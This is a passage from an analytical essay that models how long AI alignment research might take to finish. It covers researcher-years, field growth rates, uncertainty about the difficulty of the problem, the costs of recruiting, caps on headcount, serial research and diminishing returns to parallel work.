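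A one-off doubling of headcount saves less than one doubling time, which is 3.6 years. The field immediately reaches the size it would otherwise have reached 3.6 years later, but it misses the 3,148 researcher-years of work it would have done while growing to that size. This missing work is a large part of a 10,000 researcher-year project and a negligible part of a million researcher-year one.

The savings from faster growth have no such limit. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved should therefore prioritise getting people to work immediately, while someone who thinks it is an Apollo-sized problem should put more weight on whatever keeps the field growing, such as training programmes and people who can supervise newcomers. Errors in the headcount also have a limited effect on the completion date. If the field really has 1,200 researchers and the remaining effort is unchanged, the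 estimated date is at most 3.6 years too late.

### When nobody knows the target to within a factor of ten

Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* addresses problems like this. It defines a problem's difficulty as the amount of resources at which it goes from unsolved to completely solved, which is the same as an effort target. Giving every child a laptop is hard, but people can estimate what it would cost. They may not know the difficulty of achieving economical nuclear fusion, or of describing human values concretely, even to an order of magnitude.

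He proposes choosing a plausible range and giving each doubling within it the same probability (a log-uniform distribution), as in his argument for giving extra weight to early deadlines.

In a field that has always grown steadily, every doubling of total effort takes the same time. If every doubling is also equally likely to include the target, every year is equally likely to include the completion date. For targets spread over a hundredfold range, the possible dates cover

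ln(100) ÷ g = 4.605 ÷ 0.1906 = 24 years

and each year has a chance of about 4%. At 10% growth the dates would cover 48 years, and at 50% growth only 11.

Steam-engine safety took an estimated 21,000 person-years and Apollo 2.1 million, a hundredfold difference. If alignment's total lies between them, with each doubling in that range equally likely, the baseline field finishes between September 2035 and October 2059, with a 50% chance by autumn 2047. There is no special reason to think alignment's total falls between these two estimates, but they show how wide the range of dates is even for someone who is sure of the headcount and growth rate.

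Cotton-Barratt derives the constant yearly chance of solving a problem when research funding grows at a steady rate. His range for the total spending needed starts at the amount spent so far, because the problem is still unsolved. If the upper end is 100 times that amount, he finds that total spending takes the same 24 years to reach it at 21% growth. If the chance of success by then is only 50%, the chance for each year is 2% instead of 4%.

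With a constant workforce, the yearly chance would fall. A field that had done 3,148 researcher-years of work and stayed at 600 people would have a 3.8% chance in the first year and 0.4% in the fiftieth, because each doubling of the total would take twice as long as the one before.

One extra researcher-year today brings completion forward by about three hours on average, whether the field grows by 10% or 50% a year. This average covers targets from the present total effort to 100 times as much. The growth rate doesn't affect it because, at any steady rate, headcount rises by the same factor as total effort, so headcount on the completion date will be between 600 and 60,000 for these targets.

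### Learning from failure so far

Suppose someone originally thought alignment would need between 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. The baseline field has now done 3,148 researcher-years. If alignment is still unsolved, we can rule out the targets below that figure, which had a quarter of the original probability. Cotton-Barratt removes that quarter and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 100%.

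The median target then rises from 10,000 to 17,700 researcher-years, which the baseline field reaches in October 2034. Even though the problem has turned out harder than expected, the chance of success in each remaining year also rises, from 4.1% to 5.5%, because the same upper limit now leaves fewer years in which it could be solved. In the steam-and-Apollo example, someone who reached the autumn of 2047 without a solution would have to raise their estimate of the chance of success in the next year from 4% to 8%.

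The update gives odd results near the end of the range, where the chance of success in the following year approaches certainty. That conclusion is only as good as the reason for believing in an upper limit. Cotton-Barratt notes that the update also requires people to recognise success when they have it. That is doubtful for alignment if the only conclusive test is to build a superintelligence.

### Where the even spread breaks down

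A hundredfold range implies more knowledge of the difficulty than Cotton-Barratt had in mind. His rough test for an unknown difficulty is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing it, but a hundredfold range consists of two tenfold ranges with a 50% chance each. To pass the test, the range has to cover at least 3.3 orders of magnitude. In the baseline case, that spreads the completion date over 40 years, with a 2.5% chance of completion in each year.

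He also discusses problems that are partly of unknown difficulty and partly predictable and repetitive. Alignment may be one of them if, as Dearnaley expects, about half the work is routine. Suppose that 10,000 researcher-years of routine work remain, and that the unknown part needs between 100 and 10,000 more, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The baseline field then finishes in 7.5 to 10.5 years. Half the probability falls in the first four months of that period, because the routine work has to be done however easy the unknown part turns out to be.

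Conversely, if there is a slow method that will certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years, and people hope to find a faster one, much of the probability is at 100,000. Nobody has such a method for aligning a superintelligence.

People may also know enough to rule out a solution in the next few years. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of an extra $100 for fusion, which obviously won't solve the problem today. He argues that ruling out an immediate solution has little effect on the value of extra research, because the work still brings a later solution forward. It matters more for a forecast of the date, since someone who is confident that alignment will not be solved before 2030 should give those years no probability and raise the probability of later ones.

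The target so far has been for a single problem that is either solved or not, but alignment may be a collection of problems. Cotton-Barratt's *Theory behind logarithmic returns* gives an example of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, so that the hardest takes about 125 times as much work as the easiest. If researchers solve them in order of difficulty, the last 14 take as much effort as the first 86.

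A field growing at 21% a year would solve those last 14 problems in one doubling time, or 3.6 years, which is about four a year. It would have solved the earlier ones at about the same rate, apart from a slower start, because its workforce grows as fast as the problems get harder. If nobody knows how many of the 100 have to be solved before AI is safe, the probability of completion is again spread fairly evenly over the years.

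Other fields provide some evidence for this pattern. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rises in a straight line while resources grow exponentially. The number of newly approved drugs in the United States has behaved similarly. But Cotton-Barratt expects the pattern to fail near the beginning and end of a field, and alignment is young. He mentions that Roland Wagner-Döbler found a different relationship in new fields, where the number of first-rate contributors rose with the square root of the total number of contributors, as Price had found for scientists in general.

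### Davidson's forecast of human-level AI

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) used researcher-years to forecast when someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, published the report.

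He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and was told each year only how much effort was going into the research and that AGI had not arrived. He therefore left what AI systems had learned to do out of his percentages, which he meant as a starting point for a forecast.

Davidson treats research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. In one version of his model, every 1% increase in total researcher-years counts as a trial. If the field grows at a steady rate, the number of trials per year is constant, about 10 at 11% annual growth and 19 at 21%.

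He justifies this with a standard economic model in which the rate of technological progress depends on the number of researchers and on the existing level of technology, A:

rate of progress = δ × researchers × A^φ

The constant δ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ says whether past discoveries make further progress easier (above zero) or harder (below zero). If φ is less than 1, adding up the progress over time makes A proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in total effort then improves the technology by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% when φ = 0.5. Davidson also assumes that every 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, which reflects his uncertainty about how much improvement AGI requires.

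His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, given that it had not arrived by 2020, rises with the growth rate:

| Annual growth in AI researchers | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 11% |

Growth of 21% produces about 6.5 times as many trials a year as growth of 3%, but the overall chance is only about 3.5 times as high. Davidson assumes the same growth rate since 1956, so faster growth also means more failed trials before 2020, which lower the estimated chance that each new trial succeeds. With his central inputs, even extremely fast growth could not raise the overall chance above 20%. In the alignment table at the start of this section, by contrast, faster growth only adds future work, because the calculation starts from a fixed headcount of 600 and leaves out past effort.

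Davidson considered making each researcher-year a trial, but rejected the idea. In a growing field, it concentrates the probability in a short period. In the previous section's missing-insight example, each researcher-year has a one in 10,000 chance of producing the idea that alignment lacks. The chance that the baseline field finds it in a given year rises from 6% at the start to almost 10% in 2031, then drops below 4% by 2037. Davidson saw no reason for someone so uncertain about AGI to favour a particular decade. He also thought it unreasonable that, with trials defined this way, seeing a growing field fail for a thousand years would not make someone less confident of success in the next year.

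Davidson's preferred model gives more probability to early trials than to later ones and has no upper limit. He recommends the log-uniform distribution instead for someone who has good reason to believe in a limit, but warns that an arbitrary limit makes the chance for each trial arbitrary too. For example, raising the upper end of the alignment range from 100 to 1,000 times the present total lowers the yearly chance from 4.1% to 2.8%. Cotton-Barratt is less troubled by this because the limit affects the result only through its logarithm, so a large error in the limit has a modest effect.

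The choice between the two approaches matters much more. If alignment needs at most 100 times the effort to date, the baseline field has a 41% chance of reaching its target by September 2035. Davidson's central inputs for AGI, with a start in 2001 and 21% growth, give a chance of only about 10% over the same ten years. The 10% is only an illustration, because Davidson would want separate inputs for a different problem. It is lower because he initially expects ambitious research goals to take a very long time, as they usually do, while the 41% assumes that a hundredfold increase in effort will certainly be enough.

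## What happens if growth speeds up or stalls?

The completion dates so far assume that the field grows at a constant rate from now until the work is done. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley expects the field to be only about 25% done in five years if it grows at 20% a year, so he proposes raising growth to 50% a year immediately and keeping it there.

### Five years at 50% growth

In five years, headcount rises by a factor of 1.2⁵, or 2.5, at 20% annual growth, and by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, at 50%. In a field that has always grown at one rate, total effort rises by the same factor as headcount. Dearnaley gives only a fourfold increase in total effort at 50%, rather than 7.6-fold, which he attributes to a "kink" in the growth curve.

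The kink matters because the field did its past work while it was growing more slowly. A field that has always grown by 20% a year has done N₀ ÷ ln(1.2) researcher-years, which equals 5.5 years of work by its present members. If it had always grown by 50%, it would have reached its present size sooner, and its past work would equal only 2.5 years. Five years at 50% growth add

(7.59 − 1) ÷ ln(1.5) = 16.3

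years of work by the present members. The total therefore goes from 5.5 to about 21.8, slightly less than a fourfold rise. For any change of continuous rate from g₁ to g₂, total effort after t years is the effort to date multiplied by

1 + (g₁/g₂) × (e^(g₂t) − 1)

| After five years | 20% growth | 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 2.5 times | 7.6 times |
| Total effort | 2.5 times | 4.0 times |
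| Share done, if 10% now | 25% | 40% |
| Share done, if 20% now (routine work left out) | 50% | 80% |

Dearnaley calls the right-hand column "better, but still short of 100%" and hopes it might be enough to persuade governments to pause before anyone builds a superintelligence. The column also understates how close the field would be to finishing. With 7.6 times as many people, a field that was 40% done after five years would need only another 2.5 years, while one that kept growing by 20% would need another 7.6 years.

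Growth has to speed up early to help much within five years. If it stayed at 20% for two years and then rose to 50%, total effort would only triple by the end of the five years, and a field that is 10% done now would be 30% done. The two-year delay would eliminate two thirds of the improvement from an immediate rise to 50%.

The fourfold figure also depends on the field's history. Five years of 50% annual growth from the baseline 600 people would add about 9,760 researcher-years. If the field has done 3,148 researcher-years to date, as in the baseline, total effort would rise 4.1-fold. Under the estimate with gradual staffing, the field has done only 1,429, and total effort would rise 7.8-fold. A field that is 10% done now would then be 78% done by September 2030, or 45% done even at 21% growth. Under the same estimate, the workforce has grown by about 50% a year since 2020, so Dearnaley's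 proposal would continue the recent pace.

### Can the field grow by 50% a year?

Dearnaley thinks the field can grow faster because so many people want to join. Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers, rose from 460 for summer 2023 to over 1,220 for summer 2024. Another programme, MARS, had 319 applicants for January 2025 and 658 for December 2025. He says the field is short of funding, not candidates or mentors, and points out that some technology start-ups grow by 50% or 100% a year for several years, though with a lot of difficulty.

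Newer figures also show strong interest. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications for summer 2026. The table compares that summer with summer 2025, assuming the latter was the programme's eighth cohort. The numbers of fellows and mentors come from MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026* pages.

| MATS | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Growth |
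|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,454 | 2,210 | 52% |
| Fellows | 98 | 120 | 22% |
| Mentors | 57 | 100 | 75% |

Applications grew more than twice as fast as places. MATS has since started another cohort, described in *Autumn 2026*, so its places for the whole year may have grown faster than its summer places.

Growth in applications is a poor guide to growth in the workforce. In a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said applications to MATS were growing 40% to 70% a year, compared with about 25% for the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, had reported growth of 370% a year, which Kidd thought was far too fast to last. MATS had only just begun to advertise, so marketing may explain part of its increase in applications for 2026. One person can also apply to several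 programmes, then apply again the next year.

The number of trainees doesn't limit growth. A field of 600 needs 300 more people to grow by 50% in a year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published and unpublished evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships that year. Some of them probably attend more than one programme, but the total is still more than three times McAleese's count of the whole technical workforce.

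Organisations have trouble taking these people on. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a major constraint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money had this problem, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. Kidd heard much the same from hiring managers, and said that one person at some AI companies may manage 10 to 20 others, so a new recruit must soon be able to lead a team.

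Faster growth makes the shortage worse. If nobody leaves, a field growing by 21% a year always has about one person who joined in the last two years for every two who have been there longer. At 50% growth, the recent arrivals outnumber the rest by five to four. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. After two years at that rate, a team has eight recent arrivals for every person who was there at the start. A company can manage this for a while by hiring experienced people from elsewhere, including other alignment organisations, but moving people within the field doesn't make it larger.

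Dearnaley suggests bringing in experienced people from universities, corporate research groups and AI capabilities teams. The field may not yet be good at hiring them. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, based on 25 interviews, reports that some organisations receive hundreds of applications for a post (670 in one case) and still leave posts unfilled for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person, though one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 applicants per round who looked qualified. Many of these applicants came from fields such as policy, communications and operations, so the interviews are weaker evidence about hiring research supervisors.

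Advertised jobs show the same preference for experience. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The sample is small, and it leaves out both the leading AI companies and posts filled through personal contacts.

Money could ease the shortage of supervisors by attracting experienced people from better-paid work. Kidd believes METR, the evaluation group, pays more than $300,000 for most roles. At $300,000 each, 9,760 researcher-years would cost about $2.9 billion, or 1.5% of what Dearnaley says Apollo cost in today's money. But grantmakers would have to allocate that money, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen in the field worldwide, fewer than the field needs. AI companies can hire without grants, although MATS found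 that some larger organisations limited headcount internally even when they had room to grow.

The evidence supports 30% annual growth better than 50%. The workforce has grown by 31% a year since 2020 even if we assume constant staffing, which is the less favourable way of reconstructing the field's history. To sustain 50%, the field would probably have to recruit many more experienced people from outside, because it can't train supervisors as fast as it attracts beginners.

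### The cost of recruiting

Researchers who run training programmes, assess applicants or supervise beginners have less time for research. Suppose that 10% of the baseline workforce moves from research to recruitment, that this share stays constant as the field grows, and that growth rises from 21% to 30% a year as a result. These figures are invented, but they show how long faster growth takes to make up for the lost research.

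| Years from start | Research at 21% growth, everyone in research | Research at 30% growth, 10% in recruitment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 661 | 617 | −7% |
| 2 | 1,461 | 1,420 | −3% |
| 3 | 2,429 | 2,464 | +1% |
| 5 | 5,016 | 5,584 | +11% |
| 10 | 18,028 | 26,316 | +46% |

(Research is the total number of researcher-years since the start.)

At first, 540 people do research instead of 600. Faster growth closes this gap after a year and a half, but by then the field has done about 50 fewer researcher-years of work than on the original path. It makes up the lost work 2.7 years after the start.

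If the recruiters raise growth only to 25%, the field takes 5.5 years to catch up. If they raise growth to 30% but need a year to have any effect, catching up takes just over four years, and training newcomers could delay it further.

In the first year, 60 recruiters would have to bring in 54 extra people, or roughly one each. MATS's record suggests this is possible. Kidd said that 80% of its 446 past fellows, about 357 people, had found permanent work in AI safety. Even if three quarters of them would have entered the field anyway, MATS added about 90 people in just over four years, with a staff that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts at 20. The total work per recruit is higher than these figures imply, because they leave out the time of the mentors, who do much of the training.

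Recruiting on this scale would reduce total effort by 41 researcher-years if the deadline is two years away, but increase it by about 8,300 if the deadline is ten years away. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumes, the gain in that chance with a ten-year deadline is nearly 30 times the loss with a one-year deadline. Someone unsure which of these deadlines is right should therefore favour recruiting unless the one-year deadline is nearly 30 times as likely. The ratio would be lower if the people who moved into recruitment were the field's best researchers, which may well be the case because good supervisors are scarce.

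Funders face a similar choice between spending money now and investing it to spend more later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and on influence over AI developers, and the rest grows through investment returns and new donations. Cook and Corlouer use the model to find the spending plan that gives the best chance of AGI going well, allowing for uncertainty about when it will arrive.

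The table shows the share of its money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030, for different median arrival dates of AGI. A range means that Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for the same case.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

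At every level of difficulty, the funder should spend faster when AGI is likely to come sooner, just as a near deadline favours research over recruitment. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster if AGI is likely by 2030, but a reason to save if it is likely by 2050. This follows partly from the assumption that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A funder with a hard problem and plenty of time should save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

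The timing of spending matters most when AGI is likely soon. If AGI is likely by 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, the best spending plan improves the funder's result by 39% compared with spending a constant 4% a year. If AGI is likely by 2050 and the problem is hard, the improvement is less than 2%.

The model describes money, which doesn't need supervisors, so it supports the general direction of the recruiting example but not the figure of 2.7 years. Cook and Corlouer assume that the available money grows by 20% a year at first, with the growth rate falling to 8.5% over ten years. But growth that depends on a few donors can stop suddenly. They name the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the month after they published.

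### When growth stops

A temporary stall delays completion by nearly its full length if the target is large. Suppose 100,000 researcher-years remain. If the baseline field stays at 600 people for two years before growing by 21% a year again, it finishes 1.9 years late. If it grows normally for ten years and then stalls for two, it finishes 1.6 years late, because a larger workforce gets more done during the stall.

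A permanent limit on the field's size matters much more. Without a limit, a field with 100,000 researcher-years of work left would have N₀ + gR people when it finished, or about 19,700 at 21% growth and 41,100 at 50%.

In the comments on his 2025 count, McAleese listed other big scientific projects for comparison, using figures from ChatGPT with web search. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, and the particle-physics laboratory CERN has about 3,000 on site and 15,000 collaborators worldwide. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. One reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

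If the alignment field stopped growing at 5,000 people, it would reach that size in 11.1 years at 21% growth, having done about 23,100 researcher-years. The remaining 76,900 would take 5,000 people another 15.4 years. Completion would therefore take 26.5 years instead of 18.3. In general, for a maximum headcount K that the field reaches before completion,

T = ln(K/N₀) ÷ g + (R − (K − N₀)/g) ÷ K

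where the first term is the time spent growing and the second is the time spent at full size.

| Maximum headcount | 10,000 researcher-years, 21% growth | 100,000, 21% growth | 1,000,000, 21% growth | 100,000, 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 7.5 | 43.5 | 404 | 41.6 |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 26.5 | 207 | 23.1 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 110 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 7.5 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 10.4 |

For a target of 10,000 researcher-years, these limits make no practical difference, because the field reaches the target with only about 2,500 people. For a target of a million, they add decades or centuries. A limit also makes the growth rate less important. Raising growth from 21% to 50% reaches a target of 100,000 researcher-years 7.9 years sooner if there is no limit, but only 3.4 years sooner if the field can't exceed 5,000 people. Raising that limit to 10,000 instead would save almost twice as much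 time as the faster growth.

Once headcount stops rising, the wait is proportional to the remaining work. With a constant workforce of 5,000 people, doubling the remaining work from 100,000 to 200,000 researcher-years adds 20 years to the wait, compared with 3.6 years if growth continues. So a tenfold error in the target moves the date by only about twelve years if the field keeps growing, but by much more if it stalls.

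The chance of finishing in a given year falls too. In the earlier example with targets of up to 100 times the effort to date, steady growth kept that chance at 4.1%. If the field reached a limit of 5,000 people in late 2036, the chance would drop gradually to 0.9% over the next 20 years.

A real field would probably slow down gradually. In a logistic curve, the usual model for this, the growth rate falls as headcount approaches the limit, reaching half its unrestricted value at half the limit. If growth is 21% now and the limit is 5,000 people, finishing 100,000 researcher-years takes 29.7 years, three years longer than if growth continued at full speed and stopped at the limit. In the early years, this curve is hard to tell from steady growth. After five years, the logistic field would have about 1,440 people, compared with 1,556 in the baseline case.

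Price argued that science as a whole would have to level off, or there would eventually be more scientists than people. He thought this had already begun in 1961. According to Gastfriend, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein said in a 1994 speech that Price was right and that science had reached a "Big Crunch", but he relied mainly on American data. The number of doctorates awarded each year in the United States had grown exponentially until 1971 and then started to level off.

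In Gastfriend's data for five countries, the total kept growing because China awarded more and more doctorates from the 1980s on. Annual growth has fallen only from 4.7% in Price's time to 3.9%. Price's argument that growth must end was sound, but he was wrong about when. Goodstein mistook a slowdown in one country for a slowdown everywhere.

Similarly, the whole field could keep growing even if today's alignment organisations levelled off. Universities, or countries with few researchers in McAleese's count, could take over the growth, as China did for doctorates. But the pool of people alignment can recruit from is limited. At 21% growth a year, the field would reach 100,000 people in 2052, roughly Todd's high estimate of the number working on AI capabilities in 2022. At 50%, it would reach that size in 2038.

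## Do researcher-years simply add up?

By the arithmetic so far, 100,000 alignment researchers would put in as many researcher-years in under two weeks as the field did in the more than twenty years up to September 2025, but they would surely not make as much progress. People would duplicate each other's work, wait for results that only one group could supply, and spend months learning what earlier researchers already knew. So the same total of researcher-years probably achieves less when more people work for fewer years.

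### Work that has to happen in order

In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord tentatively suggests starting some research early because of what he calls serial depth. Some work has to wait for earlier work, just as builders can't put up the second storey of a skyscraper until the first is there to hold it. If avoiding a risk takes a lot of deep and novel research, the same labour may achieve less when people crowd it into the last few years.

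Some alignment researchers think this is the field's main constraint. In a toy version of their argument, alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four lines of study that take 25 years each, and adding people can't shorten them. By the formula, the baseline field would do 1,000 researcher-years in 1.4 years, but this problem would still take 25. If human-level AI were 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would leave too little time for a solution, even if the research that sped it up also completed all 900 of the parallel years.

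The case for such long lines of study comes from the history of science. General relativity required one person to spend years rebuilding basic concepts. A field can also form around slightly wrong concepts, and may then need a new generation who know the old ideas well but are young enough to abandon them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, they won't fit into five years. Studying how current models behave is at the other extreme, because many people can do it at once.

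If a serial chain of work starts now, the work takes as long as the chain or the formula's T, whichever is longer. A 15-year chain would double the wait for a target of 10,000 researcher-years, from 7.5 years to 15. It would not delay a target of 100,000, which takes the baseline field 18.3 years, but it would limit the benefit of faster growth. Raising growth from 21% to 50% would save only 3.3 years on the larger target, compared with 7.9 without the chain. Serial work therefore matters most to people who think little work remains or the field can grow very quickly. For them, slowing AI development has an advantage over recruitment because it provides more calendar time.

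More people can still help if nobody knows how long a line of study will take. Suppose that each researcher follows her own line, gets no help from the others, and needs 10 to 50 years, with every length equally likely. On average, one researcher would take 30 years, the quickest of three would take 20, the quickest of nine 14, and the quickest of 39 11. The gains shrink quickly, and no number of people can finish in under 10 years. Future growth helps even less, because someone who starts in 2035 can't finish before 2045.

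Ord calls serial depth "the factor that I am least certain of", and the examples he knows from business involve a couple of years at most. A two-year chain of sequential work would delay the baseline field only if fewer than about 1,460 researcher-years remained. But business projects seldom depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, so they may be a poor guide if alignment still needs a new insight.

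### The parallel exponent

Most research is neither strictly serial nor perfectly divisible. Economists describe the cases in between with an exponent, usually written λ (lambda):

progress per year ∝ headcount^λ

The *parallel exponent* describes how progress scales with the number of people working at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many people make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, twice as many people make about 1.4 times as much, and doubling progress takes four times as many people. If it is 0, extra people add nothing.

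Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss from duplicated research the "stepping on toes" effect. In their example of accidental duplication, two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing. Companies also duplicate work knowingly when they race for a patent. Alignment researchers rarely compete for patents, but AI companies that keep safety research private may still repeat each other's work.

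Shortages of equipment can have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, so a shortage of it could hold back AI progress. If the number of people testing models doubles while their total computing power stays the same, each person has half as much to work with.

When headcount grows at a continuous rate g, headcount^λ grows at λ × g. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that in the standard economic model, total progress over a period depends on the sum of headcount^λ over that period. The formula for the completion date therefore keeps its shape, with λg in place of g:

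T = (1/(λg)) × ln(1 + λgR/N₀)

A researcher-year achieves less in a crowded field, so R now means, more precisely, the remaining work measured at today's productivity. One unit is the work an average member of the present field of 600 does in a year.

With an exponent of 0.5, the effective rate is 0.1906 × 0.5 = 0.0953, the continuous rate for 10% a year. A field that grows by 21% a year then progresses as if it were growing by 10%. The table shows the wait in years for the baseline field.

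| Parallel exponent | 10,000 researcher-years | 100,000 researcher-years | 1,000,000 researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 18.3 | 30.2 |
| 0.75 | 8.5 | 22.5 | 38.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 29.7 | 53.2 |
| 0.2 | 12.9 | 52.3 | 109 |
| 0 | 16.7 | 167 | 1,667 |

The exponent changes the completion date by a few years if the target is small, because the field finishes before it gets very crowded, but it matters as much as the growth rate if the target is large. With an exponent of 0.5 and 100,000 researcher-years remaining, the field would have about 171,000 people on the completion date, 285 times as many as now. They would make only 17 times as much progress a year, so the average researcher would achieve a seventeenth of what one achieves today.

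If someone starts from the fraction of the work already done, and the field has always grown steadily, the exponent simply divides the wait:

T = ln(1/f) ÷ (λg)

A field that is 10% done then needs 24.2 years at an exponent of 0.5, compared with 12.1 at an exponent of 1.

Targets from large historical projects need adjusting, because those projects were crowded too. Crewed spaceflight took roughly 2.0 million person-years between 1960 and 1972, or about 154,000 people at a time. If the exponent is 0.5, those people achieved about as much as 125,000 person-years would have at the productivity of a team of 600. The baseline field would need 31.9 years to match that, slightly less than the 33.9 years it would need to reach 2.0 million researcher-years with no crowding. Applying the 0.5 exponent to the field but keeping the full 2.0 million as the target counts the crowding twice and gives 60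 years.

### What economists have estimated

Jones and Williams worked out a lower limit for the exponent λ in American industrial research. When progress rises with effort^λ, the last unit of effort adds λ times as much as the average unit, so comparing the two gives λ. Their low estimates were 30% for the yearly return on extra research spending and 2.2% for research spending as a share of business output. If every unit of spending had contributed as much as the last one, research would have raised productivity by 0.30 × 2.2% = 0.66% a year. Productivity grew by 1.25% a year, which makes λ about 0.66 ÷ 1.25 = 0.53.

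This calculation attributes all productivity growth to research. If research caused only half of it, λ would be slightly above 1. Including government research, which brings the spending share to 3.1%, would by itself raise λ to 0.74.

Other estimates are much lower. Jones and Williams cite Kortum's 1992 estimate of about 0.2 but doubt it because it relies on patents, whose numbers showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled the results of many studies and also found an average of about 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, the measure closest to a count of alignment researchers.

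Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use an exponent of 1 and check their results with 0.75, noting that there is no consensus. They have a good reason to choose 1, because they measure research effort by dividing spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a less talented recruit on a lower salary counts as less than one researcher. That reason doesn't apply to McAleese's headcount of alignment researchers, which gives everyone the same weight, so any fall in average talent has to appear in the exponent.

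Bloom and colleagues also expect less duplication when research expands gradually than when it doubles within a year. American research effort grew by 4.3% a year from the 1930s and took about 75 years to increase 23-fold. The baseline alignment field would grow that much in 16 years. Estimates from slowly growing industries may therefore be too optimistic for alignment.

On the other hand, Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Michael Kremer's suggestion that the exponent could be above 1, because researchers benefit from a larger network. This is most plausible for a small field, where many people still lack colleagues working on the same problem.

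Better statistics have not settled the question. Erdil and colleagues fitted the standard model to American data from 1948 to 2014 and got an exponent of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, which would mean that the number of researchers made no difference. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together so steadily that it is hard to tell a low exponent from problems that get harder over time. The 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for separating the two effects.

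*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty and uses a value of 0.75, following Bloom and colleagues. For alignment, 0.5 to 1 is a reasonable working range, though the evidence for it comes from other kinds of research. Across that range, the baseline field would take 18 to 30 years to do 100,000 researcher-years of work at today's productivity.

### When later problems are harder

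Research can also slow down because people solve the easier problems first, which would happen even in a field that never grew. The economist Charles Jones drew attention to evidence of such a slowdown in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Many models of economic growth at the time predicted that more research would make an economy grow faster, and Jones argued that the history of industrial countries contradicted them.

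Bloom and colleagues measured the decline. They define research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. In computer chips, the number of transistors kept doubling every two years, but each doubling came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The table adds figures for Germany and China from the OECD's *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?*

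| Area | Average yearly fall in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% | 14 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 |
| Seed yields | about 5% | 14 |
| Individual firms | about 10% | 7 |
| Germany | 5.2% | 13 |
| China | 23.8% | 3 |

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is included. For chips, the fall is 8-fold on the narrowest measure of the whole industry's research spending, 26-fold on the broadest, and 347-fold if only Intel is included. Intel's research grew far faster than the industry's because the company was tiny in 1971. Counting alignment researchers at only a few young organisations could mislead in the same way.

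Some recent studies dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms get more patents for each unit of research than they used to, although they now grow less for a given number of patents. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that returns to research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It concludes that new ideas make rivals' technology obsolete sooner, which could explain why more effective research hasn't produced faster growth overall. A safety method could likewise become obsolete when developers change how they build AI systems.

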